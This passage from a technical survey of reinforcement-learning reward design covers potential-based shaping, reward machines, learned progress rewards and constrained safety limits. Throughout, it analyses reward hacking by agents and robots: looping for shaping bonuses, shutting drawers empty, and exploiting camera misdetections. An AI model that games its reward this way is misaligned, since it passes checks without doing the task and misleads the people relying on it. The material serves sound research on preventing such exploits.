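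The guarantee also assumes that Φ stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists among its open questions how quickly a reward can adapt during training without destabilising the learner. The question matters for any reward model retrained as the policy improves.

### The same best policy, but different learning

Even when the cancellation works perfectly, it does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy easily. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with agents that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid and could see only a small area around themselves. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, a line of lava did, and stepping into it ended the episode with no reward. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and extra reward.

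One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. A third lowered the straight-line score next to lava. A forward-only version of the straight-line reward ignored every move away from the goal. The table shows the lava task with the larger, 7 × 7 view. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

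| Extra reward | Final success | Agents that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1/10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3/10 | 53.3% |
| Straight-line potential, lower next to lava | 64% | 1/10 | 56.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0/10 | 28.9% |
| Forward-only reward | 0% | 10/10 | 7.7% |

The forward-only agents behaved like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent. None of the 20 agents across the two tasks learned to reach the goal, and after training they looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to the return from reaching the goal. The straight-line potential gave agents the same information about distance but removed the net reward for looping, and most agents trained with it learned the task.

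The shortest-path potential helped because agents without extra reward mostly failed to find the opening. Its advantage over no extra reward was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). In the lava task, the straight-line potential showed no clear benefit and more than doubled early deaths.

The rule for terminal states explains the extra deaths. The potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava must also be 0 because it is a terminal state. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the extra reward adds up to the same total either way, so walking into lava is never the best policy. But an untrained agent moves almost at random, and its training algorithm relies heavily on rewards over short stretches.

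In the wall task with the smaller, 5 × 5 view, three of ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten agents without extra reward learned. When the potential is negative, the formula gives a small bonus for standing still, and the bonus is larger further from the goal. Without discounting, the stuck agents' failed episodes earned 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised the potential of every non-terminal state by 1, which turned the bonus into a penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned. They conclude that the bonus alone does not explain the loops, and the cause remains unknown. They chose this follow-up after seeing the first results, and both tasks are small, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

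Similar difficulties appear in a much harder environment, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that turn a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states into a form that preserves the best policies. One existing method gradually reduces the bonus to zero before training ends, and another takes all of it back on the last step of each episode. None of the existing methods did better in the game than the unmodified bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

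Forbes and colleagues instead propose correcting the bonus only where it would change which action looks best, and report that this works better than the unmodified bonus. The method uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to decide when a correction is needed, so in practice its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### A missing safety requirement stays missing

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, including any unsafe ones. For example, the robot that yanks the drawer open sometimes topples the cabinet. If the original reward is 1 for a stored object and 0 otherwise, yanking has an expected return of 0.6 and opening the drawer gently has 0.4. Both policies start from the same state, so any potential shifts both returns by the same amount, and yanking still has the higher return.

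A designer might try to discourage yanking by giving a low Φ to states in which the cabinet leans. The robot would lose some reward when the cabinet started to lean, but would get it back when the cabinet settled upright. If the cabinet fell and ended the episode, the robot would also get the reward back, under the rule for terminal states. The third row of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's table is a small test of the same idea. Lowering the potential next to lava did not detectably change how quickly the agents learned, and early deaths were no less common than with the plain straight-line potential.

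To make gentle opening the better policy, the designer has to change the original reward or restrict what the robot can do. A large enough penalty for toppling the cabinet would work if it stays in the reward and doesn't cancel out.

The CoastRunners reward has the same gap. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling because it was not potential-based. Making it potential-based would have stopped the boat from gaining reward by circling. But the game's score didn't directly reward progress around the course, so the designers would also have had to add a reward for finishing the race.

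Even if the original reward includes every safety requirement, the guarantee covers only the best policy, not the agent's behavior while it is still learning. In the grid, an agent that walks into lava starts again, but a robot learning on real hardware could break something each time it makes a similar mistake.

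## Skipping prerequisites

Potential-based shaping stops a robot from gaining extra reward by repeatedly opening and shutting the drawer. It has no effect on a robot that opens the drawer once, leaves the object on the table and shuts the drawer, because that robot never repeats a stage. The robot still gets a return of 2, compared with 1.8 for one that tries the whole task, because the check on the last stage passes even if the middle stage was skipped.

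### Why the current image is not enough

A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside, so any reward computed only from the last camera image gives both outcomes the same value, no matter how good the reward network is.

A scale under the drawer would solve this without any memory of earlier steps. But some requirements don't affect the final state. Suppose a robot must switch off the power before it opens an electrical panel, and switch it back on at the end. The panel ends up in the same state whether or not the power was off during the work, so the reward has to depend on the history of the attempt.

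A learned reward model needs both access to that history and training examples in which it matters. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that takes every camera frame so far and a written instruction, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1. The training target at frame t of a T-frame demonstration is t/T, or 0 if the instruction belongs to a different video. To imitate failures, Zhang and colleagues play part of a demonstration backwards, as SARM does, so that a robot that has just grasped a cup seems to drop it again. If the clip is rewound just after the drawer opens, it looks like the robot is closing the drawer empty. But the method doesn't produce examples of skipped or reordered stages in general, and a later test found that the model was poor at detecting them.

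### A reward machine for the drawer

One way to give a reward a memory is to write it as a small state machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this idea, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a cleaner definition. A reward machine has a finite set of states of its own, separate from the states of the environment. The designer lists the events that matter, and a labelling function L works out which of them are true after each step. If the agent's action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves from its state u to

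u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

and pays the reward δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In this simple form of the machine, the functions δᵤ and δᵣ are just tables that the designer fills in. Five rows are enough for the drawer task. Any event without a row changes nothing and pays nothing.

| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Drawer opens | Opened | 1 |
| Opened | Object goes in | Filled | 1 |
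| Opened | Drawer shuts | Opened | 0 |
| Filled | Object comes out | Opened | −1 |
| Filled | Drawer shuts | End | 1 |

Prerequisite gating gives a reward only once its prerequisites hold. With it, a robot that opens the drawer and shuts it empty earns 1 instead of 2. A robot that tries the whole task still earns 1.8 on average, so training no longer favours the shortcut. More generally, a robot that tries the whole task and places the object with probability p earns 1 + 2p on average, which is more than 1 whenever p is above 0.

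The table also lets the robot recover from mistakes. A robot that shuts the drawer too early can reopen it, put the object in and still earn the remaining 2. Reopening the drawer earns no reward, because the machine never returns to its start state. If the object comes out again, the −1 cancels the reward for placing it (ignoring discounting).

Gating still depends on the labelling function being correct, though. Suppose the robot can hold the object over the drawer in a pose that the camera system wrongly registers as inside with probability f. The robot then drops the object behind the cabinet, out of view, and shuts the drawer. Its expected return is 1 + 2f, which is higher than the return from attempting the task properly whenever f is greater than p, the probability of placing the object correctly. A robot that places the object correctly 40% of the time would therefore get a higher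 return from a pose that causes a false detection half the time.

The policy also needs the machine's current state as an input. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent on a grid fetches coffee and takes it to an office. The right move from a square can depend on whether the agent already has the coffee, which its position doesn't show. When the policy receives both the position and the machine's state, the reward depends only on the current step, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies with its usual guarantees. The table can also speed up learning, because it gives the reward each step would have received in any other state of the machine. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee can use that experience to learn the route for later.

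A machine can also include safety conditions. In the same example, the episode ends without reward if the agent steps on a decoration and breaks it. But a finite machine can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how many times something has happened. Correct gating also doesn't guarantee a good policy for the whole task if each stage has its own policy. One of the paper's learning methods trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, to make that move as fast as possible. The agent then heads for the nearest coffee, even if getting coffee elsewhere would make the whole trip shorter.

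History can enter a shaping reward too. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, let the potential depend on h, the list of all states visited so far:

F(h, h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Their Φ is a constant times the number of subgoals reached. The sum telescopes as it does for ordinary potentials, so they argue that the best policies stay the same. For the drawer, this means the gate must still be in the main reward.

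### Orders that leave a choice

The drawer task has only one valid order, but many tasks allow several. The notation a ≺ b means that a must come before b. An agent that has to bring both coffee and mail to an office must satisfy coffee ≺ office and mail ≺ office, but it can fetch the coffee and mail in either order. Requirements like these, which order some pairs of steps and leave others free, form a partial order. Toro Icarte and colleagues represent this example with a machine that has separate states for carrying nothing, only coffee, only mail, and both.

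The robot that hooks the drawer open with its elbow succeeded half the time but lost the reward for opening, which required the gripper to be on the handle. The machine above has a row for the drawer opening but none for how it is opened. If the elbow robot's failures also come after the drawer is open, it now earns 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, compared with 1.8 for the other robot, so the rewards match their ranking on the true objective.

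Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, measured how much an unnecessarily strict order hurts an agent's performance. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-like grid builds a bridge, either from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A planning algorithm finds every partial-order plan for the goal, and their method builds one reward machine that accepts all of them. They prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because any policy available under the single-plan machine is also available under theirs.

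The experiments covered three tasks, each with ten maps and 10 million training steps per agent. Agents using the permissive machine earned the highest reward on all three. On one map, where the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine found the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching the gold over a rope bridge needed 63, and one restricted to an iron bridge never learned to finish. However, an agent with the permissive machine learns more slowly because it has more ways of doing the task to explore. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions.

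### Learning the order from demonstrations

Someone has to list the events and their order for all of these machines. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to learn both from videos, and their motivating example is an empty drawer.

They cut each demonstration into segments and, half the time, add a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped, so that opening, placing and closing becomes opening, closing and placing. The copy keeps its normal progress labels until the first frame that is out of place, and every label from there on is 0. For a 300-frame demonstration with three equal segments, the label at frame t in the first round of training is (t/300)², which reaches 0.11 when the drawer is open. The label then climbs to 1 in the original but drops to 0 in the shuffled copy. A second round repeats the training with segment boundaries placed at bends in the model's own progress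 curve.

A model can only use these examples if it retains information about what happened earlier. The network processes 100 frames at a time and keeps a summary of older frames in a recurrent memory, so evidence that the object went in can remain available after the object is out of view. SARM's input included only the first frame and about the last eight seconds.

The reward model can still be wrong about behaviour that no demonstration contains, so Chen, Cao and colleagues correct it during reinforcement learning. They flag an attempt if it fails but its score rose above 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, one training step pushes the scores for all three towards 0. This catches an exploit that the policy uses most of the time, but it can miss a rarer one. If flagged attempts occur independently at a rate of one in two, the first run of three takes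 14 attempts on average. At one in five, it takes 155, which is more than the 120 attempts per task in the real-robot training.

A separate test of the reward model used 180 new demonstrations and a reordered copy of each. The table shows how often each model gave the correct version a higher average score, and the success rates of the policies trained on the two rewards. In simulation, each policy had 150 trials per task.

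| | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order scored higher | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Success on 18 simulated tasks | 22.6% | 31.8% |
| Nine tasks with strong dependencies | 23.6% | 37.8% |
| Nine tasks with weak dependencies | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| Success on four real-robot tasks | 10/40 | 23/40 |

ReWiND's 55% is close to chance, although its input includes the whole history. It did nearly as well as RoboLongR on rewound videos, which resemble its training data. The gap between the average scores of correct and rewound videos was 0.36 for ReWiND and 0.39 for RoboLongR. For reordered videos, the gaps were 0.04 and 0.40. So a model seems to detect the kinds of error that its training included.

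The same point limits what the 90% means. RoboLongR trained on some of the kinds of swap used in the test, and a swap leaves a visible jump where the drawer is suddenly open again, so a model could score well by spotting the jump. As a control, Chen, Cao and colleagues replaced a segment with the matching one from another demonstration, which leaves a cut but keeps the order valid. This lowered RoboLongR's average score by only 0.05, so cuts in general don't explain the result. But these cuts are smoother than the ones in the swaps, because the method picks segments whose start and end conditions match, and the researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of cut are not equivalent.

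The success rates fit the idea that order matters. RoboLongR's was 14.2 percentage points higher than ReWiND's on tasks such as storing an item in a drawer or stacking chairs, but 4.2 points higher on tasks such as setting a table, where most orders work. Chen, Cao and colleagues assigned the tasks to these groups before training any policy, so they could not have chosen the groups to suit the results. They caution that the groups also require different handling skills. A third reward model, which predicted the current stage and penalised moving back to an earlier one, reached a success rate of 20.1%, lower than ReWiND's, so penalising backward moves was no substitute for learning to recognise skipped steps.

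Removing only the shuffled stages lowered success from 31.8% to 24.3%, most of the way back to ReWiND's rate. Removing correction alone lowered it to 28.4%, and removing recurrent memory alone lowered it to 28.9%. The small loss from removing memory is surprising, since the method was designed around the need for history. The loss may be small because the model still had direct access to up to 100 frames, and because in many tasks the evidence stays in view, as when one cup has to support another. Removing the stage schedule, which changes an input to the policy as training progresses, lowered success by 2 points. One round of reward training gave 28.8%, and a third round raised success only from 31.8% to 32.0%.

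On the real robot, the method stored an object in a drawer in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for ReWiND. It also succeeded more often at wiping a board (7 against 5), stacking cups and moving them into a basket (5 against 2), and building a small arch (4 against 1). An annotator who didn't know which method was running judged the videos. With ten trials per task, each individual result is very uncertain, but the total of 23 successes against 10 is harder to attribute to chance.

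The comparison favours RoboLongR in that its correction step uses the success signal at the end of each attempt, while ReWiND's reward stayed fixed. The original ReWiND also adds a bonus for success, which the shared training procedure, as described, lacks. Correction alone can't explain the difference in simulation, since RoboLongR without it still beat ReWiND by almost 6 points.

It is less clear how many of ReWiND's failures were skipped prerequisites. Chen, Cao and colleagues recorded some failed attempts with missing steps, and ReWiND gave them substantial reward, while RoboLongR mostly scored them lower than valid ones. However, the typical failures they list for the trained policies are missed grasps, premature releases, collisions and inaccurate placements. They don't report how many policies learned to shut empty drawers. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can reward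 skipping a step, but weaker evidence that training leads a robot to skip it.

RoboLongR's policy also lacks its reward model's memory. It acts on current observations and a stage number that stays fixed throughout an attempt. If the object is out of view in a half-open drawer, the reward model may have a record of whether it went in, but the policy's inputs don't show this.

### Multiplying the checks

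*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies gating to language models that work through a series of images with visual tools. In one task, the agent reads the text on several images and later has to identify which image contained a certain word. By then the images are no longer in its input, so it needs to have written down each word and the image it came from.

Each task is a graph of subgoals in which arrows mark the prerequisites. A program checks whether the evidence for subgoal i is valid at step t and sets bᵢ to 1 or 0. The subgoal counts as verified only if

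zᵢ = bᵢ × (the product of bⱼ over all direct and indirect prerequisites j)

equals 1. A single missing prerequisite makes the product 0. Progress Φ is the weighted share of verified subgoals. A robot that opens the drawer and shuts it empty has b = 1, 0, 1 for the three stages, so z = 1, 0, 0 and Φ = 1/3. Without the product it would be 2/3. These are the earlier returns of 1 and 2 divided by three.

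The training reward is the change in Φ at each step, minus a penalty for errors. While a retrieval subgoal is still unverified, the agent also gets partial credit for each required record it finds. The larger of the two models tested, with 7 billion parameters, completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with every subgoal verified when trained this way, compared with 48.5% when trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Part of the gain came from assigning reward to single actions rather than whole attempts. With action-level updates in both cases, the graph reward raised completion from 53.5% to 60.0%.

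Chen, Qin and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on a model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of tasks completed with every subgoal verified. They scored every variant with the same full checks, regardless of which reward it was trained on.

| Training reward | 500 tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| No prerequisite gates | 25.2% | 14.5% |
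| No gate on the final answer only | 23.4% | 14.5% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Cumulative reward | 22.6% | 12.0% |

The cumulative reward adds Φ itself at every step, so it rewards lingering with partial evidence. Rewarding the change in Φ instead raised the completion rate on the 500 tasks by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6). Removing all the gates lowered it by only 0.6 points, or 3 tasks. If that comparison is about as noisy as the first, the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The other results also look like noise, since removing just one gate did more harm than removing all of them, and a model trained on a random graph reached 24.6%, close to both.

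Prerequisites still matter in this system, and each check already includes them. For example, a written note passes its check only if it cites the successful tool call that produced its text. An agent that skips the reading step therefore can't pass the writing step's check, with or without a gate. In the drawer task, the equivalent would be removing the gate from a closing stage whose own check already tested for the object. The penalty for errors also discourages skipping, because it applies to unsupported answers.

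The ablation does show that a second safeguard adds little once the individual checks are strict. Gating still has one function of its own, which is to withdraw the credit for everything that relied on a stored record if that record later becomes invalid. An ungated reward withdraws only the credit for the record. A test of gating itself would need checks that look only at the current step, like a camera pointed at a closed drawer. The experiment also measured completed tasks, not how often the agents collected credit for unsupported steps.

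The remaining tests show how much the results depend on the agent's own record of earlier steps. With writing disabled, the 3-billion-parameter model answered none of the 200 held-out tasks, compared with 42 normally. With corrupted notes, it answered 7, none of which passed the strict check. Letting the model choose what to write, rather than storing observations automatically, raised strict completion by an average of 7.75 points across two retrieval methods. Removing the partial credit for retrieved records lowered completions from 129 to 122 of the 500 tasks and from 31 to 26 of the 200.

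### Unknown prerequisites and valid detours

Gating can only enforce prerequisites that somebody has identified or a model has learned. Suppose the object is a battery that the robot must disconnect before storing it. If no row of the machine includes disconnecting, the robot earns the full 3 for leaving a live battery in a closed drawer. The theory has the same limit, since Varricchione and colleagues guarantee the best policy for the goal only if their planning model contains every condition that such a policy passes through.

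RoboLongR learns the order of stages from demonstrations, so it needs no list of prerequisites, but it learns whatever order people happened to use. If they always disconnected the battery before the recording began, the videos contain no evidence that it matters. RoboLongR's correction step can also expose an unlisted prerequisite if skipping it makes the task fail. But the drawer task counted as a success when the object was inside a fully closed drawer, which can happen with the battery still connected. Some methods learn the reward machine from the agent's experience and revise it when new attempts contradict it. Varricchione and colleagues point out that these methods need successful attempts to learn from, which are rare in long tasks with sparse rewards. They also can't discover a prerequisite that never affects the reward they observe. If a safety condition appears in neither the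 demonstrations nor the outcome, someone who knows the task has to write it down.

A reward can also err in the opposite direction, by enforcing an order that the task doesn't require. RoboLongR's shuffled copies get a label of 0 even if the new order is valid, which Chen, Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. In their ranking test, half of the 180 pairs come from the nine tasks with weak dependencies, such as setting up chess pieces in any order. An accuracy of 90% means that at most 18 pairs went wrong, so the model gave the reordered version a lower score in at least 72 of those 90 pairs. Some of these versions may be invalid anyway, because a cut can fall in the middle of a movement, but where the new order was acceptable, the test counts the lower score as correct when it is a mistake.

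If a robot shuts the drawer too early and then reopens it to correct the mistake, labels like RoboLongR's would stay at 0 for the rest of the attempt. A model that reproduced them accurately would give the robot no reward for recovering. The correction step also lowers the score of a whole failed attempt, including stages that the robot completed properly.

Strict evidence checks may have the same fault. With a shared set of tools, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 34.5% of the 200 tasks from Chen, Qin and colleagues, but only 2.5% of its attempts passed every check. The researchers take such gaps as a sign that an answer can be correct without proper evidence behind it. But the model may sometimes have had good evidence and not recorded it in the required form. The two scores don't show which happened more often.

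Explicit partial orders avoid most of these errors. The drawer machine gives full reward for a recovery, and a permissive machine accepts every order that its planning model allows. The product rule is similarly flexible, because work done early can count as soon as its last missing prerequisite is in place. It is also more compact, because it needs only ten checks for setting out ten items in any order, while a machine has to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of items already placed. But all of these methods need a written list of prerequisites, which learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

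## Accumulating risk that cannot be undone

A robot can meet every prerequisite in the right order and still reach a point from which it can't recover the task. A skipped step can make a task unrecoverable, but so can a series of steps that the robot completes slightly badly.

Suppose a two-armed robot moves a glass jar to a shelf and passes it from one gripper to the other five times on the way. At first the fingers overlap the jar by 40 mm. In every transfer the jar slips 6 mm before the new grip is firm, leaving 34, 28, 22, 16 and finally 10 mm. A transfer passes the check if the jar is off the table and in the receiving gripper, so all five transfers are rewarded. In the sixth stage the arm swings up towards the shelf and the jar falls.

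### The point of no return

After any of the first four transfers, the robot could have put the jar down and taken a fresh grip. Suppose that below 15 mm the jar will probably fall whatever the robot does, even if it tries to lower the jar to the table. The fifth transfer then leads to an unrecoverable state, although the jar is still intact. To define this exactly, let

R(s) = the highest probability, over all available policies, of getting from state s to a safe state before any harm occurs

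A state is unrecoverable if R(s) is below some acceptable level, such as 0.95. For the jar, R might be 0.98 at 16 mm and 0.3 at 10 mm.

Kim and colleagues' definition of safety covers unrecoverable task states as well as injury and damage. By that standard, the robot has failed by the end of the fifth transfer, before anything breaks. The risk builds up over five stages and the harm appears in the sixth, so a designer who looks only at where the jar breaks would try to fix the wrong stage.

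Whether a state is recoverable depends on what the robot can do. A third arm or a person standing nearby might save the jar at 10 mm. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of an agent that has only glue to repair a broken glass.

The same work also gives a reward-based definition, under which an environment is recoverable if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. An irreversible change then counts as harmless if the agent can earn just as much reward afterwards, which makes sense for frying an egg. But the definition depends on the reward being right. If the stage rewards ignore broken glass and the robot can move on to the next jar, an environment full of broken jars counts as recoverable.

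### How small risks add up

Suppose every stage of a task has a 2% chance of irreversible failure, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The chance of at least one such failure in n stages is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives a total risk of 18.3% for ten stages and about 64% for fifty. Keeping the total below 1% for fifty stages would require a risk of no more than about 0.02% per stage, or one in 5,000.

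The total risk depends on how failures at different stages are related. If 2% of jars are greasy and would slip at any stage, while the rest never slip, the risk is 2% however many stages there are. If failures at different stages never coincide, ten stages with an average risk of 2% each give a total of 20%. So measuring each stage separately isn't enough to determine the risk of the whole task.

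The risk at each stage can also grow with the length of the task. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) tested seven existing robot policies in two simulators, with 50 attempts per task. It counted safety violations per trigger, meaning an occasion when a safety rule applies, such as the start of a grasp. On 50 kitchen tasks, the average rate rose from about 0.03 on the simplest tasks to about 0.075 on the long ones. If each trigger led to at most one violation and violations were independent, the chance of at least one violation over ten triggers would be 26% at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one.

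Most of these violations were brief, and the rates don't show how many left the robot in an unrecoverable state. The long tasks differed from the simple ones in more than length. The other simulator had no long tasks and showed no such rise. Huang and colleagues also didn't vary how the policies had been rewarded, so we can't tell from the result whether stage rewards make the problem worse.

The results show that successful attempts can still include violations. Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, depending on the policy. For plating and serving food, however, the rate was higher among successes (about 0.10) than among all attempts (about 0.06).

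One of the rules requires a grasp to stay stable from pickup to release. A robot can break it without dropping anything, so the rule is stricter than the check on the jar. But it applies to each grasp separately. If 6 mm of slip is within its tolerance, the robot would pass all five times and the jar would still end up at 10 mm.

### Why late harm hardly counts

Discounting makes the problem worse when harm comes long after the choice that caused it. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps later is worth

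100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

now, which is less than a single immediate stage reward of 1. A policy that maximises the discounted return will therefore take the reward even if the harm is certain. If the harm has only a 2% chance of happening, the penalty would have to exceed about 7,600 to change the decision. With γ = 0.999, the original penalty of 100 would be worth about 61 instead.

Harm that occurs after the episode ends does not affect its reward. If the robot leaves the jar on the edge of the shelf and it falls a minute later, the episode may already have ended with full reward.

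Stage rewards can add to this effect even when the harm comes soon. Suppose the robot has just finished the fourth transfer, with 16 mm of overlap left. It can do the fifth transfer now and try to reach the shelf 50 steps later, which works 30% of the time. Or it can first spend 100 steps taking a fresh grip and then do the same two stages, which raises the chance of reaching the shelf to 98%. The table shows the return from each choice if every rewarded stage gives 1 and breaking the jar has no penalty.

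| Rewards | Carry on | Take a fresh grip |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the shelf only, γ = 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Both stages, γ = 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| Both stages, no discounting | 1.30 | 1.98 |

If the robot is rewarded only at the shelf, the safer choice of taking a fresh grip is slightly better. Adding a reward for the transfer doubles the value of continuing with the current grip, because the robot gets that reward immediately and almost regardless of its grip. Without discounting, the robot would still take the fresh grip.

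A penalty of 1.5 for breaking the jar would be enough in this case, because the jar breaks only 50 steps later. A designer could also apply the penalty when the robot enters an unrecoverable state instead of when the harm appears. That shortens the delay, but it requires a way to recognise such states.

### Limits on average cost

Another approach is to take safety out of the reward and make it a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Altman set out in a 1999 book, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The problem is to

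maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Yanking the drawer open instead of opening it gently raises the robot's expected stage return from 1.8 to 2.2, but topples the cabinet in 5% of attempts, compared with none for gentle opening. If the cabinet may topple in at most 2% of attempts on average, a robot that yanks at random in 40% of its attempts meets that limit exactly. Its expected return is 1.96, the highest that any mixture of the two policies can achieve within the limit.

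*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) credits Altman with the general results behind this example. The best policy under a limit may have to be random, and linear programming can find it. That works for small problems with known dynamics. For larger ones, a common method is the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price λ:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

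Training raises λ while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. For the cabinet, the right value of λ is 8, where yanking and the alternative tie because 2.2 − 8 × 0.05 = 1.8. The robot should always yank if λ is lower and never yank if it is higher. At 8, either choice is equally good, so λ alone doesn't determine that the robot should yank 40% of the time.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted the policy to stay close to the limit throughout training. Their method uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward, as long as the estimated cost stays within d and the average divergence between the old and new policies is at most δ. The estimates can be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the limit, but by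 no more than

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one.

This bound is proven but very loose for long tasks. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows an excess of 14, although the cabinet can topple only once per attempt, so the total cost never exceeds 1. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees the limit exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical.

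Even a policy that meets the limit can cause disasters, because the limit applies to an average. A robot that opens 100 drawers a day under a limit of 0.02 can topple two cabinets a day and stay within it. When harms vary in size, an average of 1 could mean a scrape scored as 1 in every attempt, or a disaster scored as 100 in one attempt out of a hundred. The designer can set a stricter limit, but rare disasters are hard to measure during training. If one attempt in a hundred ends in disaster, 37% of batches of 100 attempts contain none. The estimated average in those batches is zero, so training does not push the policy to be more careful.

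Discounting can also hide late damage from a cost limit. Achiam and colleagues discount cost at the same rate as reward, as does *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026). With γ = 0.99, a robot that topples the cabinet at step 500 of every attempt has an expected discounted cost of 0.0066. That is within a limit of 0.01, which the designer may have meant to allow toppling in one attempt in a hundred. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor, which the designer could set closer to 1, but still describes the limit on average cost as the standard objective.

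In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found that average cost can hide unsafe behaviour even when only the starting position is random. They designed a double-pendulum task in which safety and performance conflict. Policies trained with a limit on average cost favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but in some attempts they behaved much like a policy trained with no limit. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of constrained reinforcement learning in general, because its guarantees usually concern expected cost and may permit violations in individual states.

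A designer can instead limit the average harm over the worst attempts, known as the conditional value at risk. If one attempt in a hundred causes 100 units of harm and the others cause none, the overall average is 1 but the average over the worst 5% is 20. Sootla and colleagues tested a version of this limit. It failed on a simulated reaching task and did fairly well on two small navigation tasks, but a significant number of attempts could still exceed the limit.

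### A limit for each stage or one budget

A danger can build up across stages even when each stage stays within its limit. Suppose the designer allows 7 mm of slip per transfer. The robot stays within this limit five times and ends up with a grip it can't recover from. Probabilities also accumulate. Ten stages that each meet a 2% risk limit can have a total risk of 18.3%. A limit of 0.2% per stage would keep the total just under 2%, but it may be impossible to meet in a difficult stage and needlessly loose in an easy one.

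Sauté RL uses one budget for the whole attempt and gives the policy the remaining amount as part of the state. If l is the safety cost of the current step and z is the remaining budget, the update is

z′ = (z − l) / γ_l, starting from z = d

where γ_l is the discount factor for safety costs. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so the update is plain subtraction. For the jar, a budget of 25 mm would fall to 19, 13, 7 and 1 after four transfers. A fifth would bring it to −5.

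Once the remaining budget z is negative, the method replaces the task cost with a large penalty n at every step. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, not just on average. Because the policy receives z as an input, it can take more risk when most of the budget remains and less when little is left.

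In the pendulum swing-up task, every test attempt with Sauté RL stayed within the budget, while the methods with average limits had attempts that exceeded it. In the harder navigation tasks, Sauté RL exceeded the budget in a few attempts, while the methods with average limits did so regularly. The drawback was that in some attempts the policy stayed safe but did badly at the task. These tests support the method, but they don't establish that it stays within the budget with probability one. Even 500 attempts without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

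Sootla and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum policy behaved as if it had no limit. Without the remaining budget as an input, it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. Raising the penalty, n, to 100 reduced the number of unsafe attempts, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

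Taking a fresh grip on the jar restores the overlap but not the budget, because safety costs can never be negative. After four transfers the robot would have only 1 mm of budget left, even if its new grip were perfect. A running budget suits harm that only accumulates, such as wear on a part. When the robot can undo the danger, the designer should track the danger itself, which here is the current overlap. The objective also doesn't reward unused budget, so a robot that reaches the last stage with plenty left has no incentive to handle the jar gently.

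A strict budget may also be impossible to meet. If even the most careful transfer has a small chance of dropping the jar, no policy can guarantee zero drops. An infinite penalty then makes every policy infinitely bad, so the careful one scores no better than the others.

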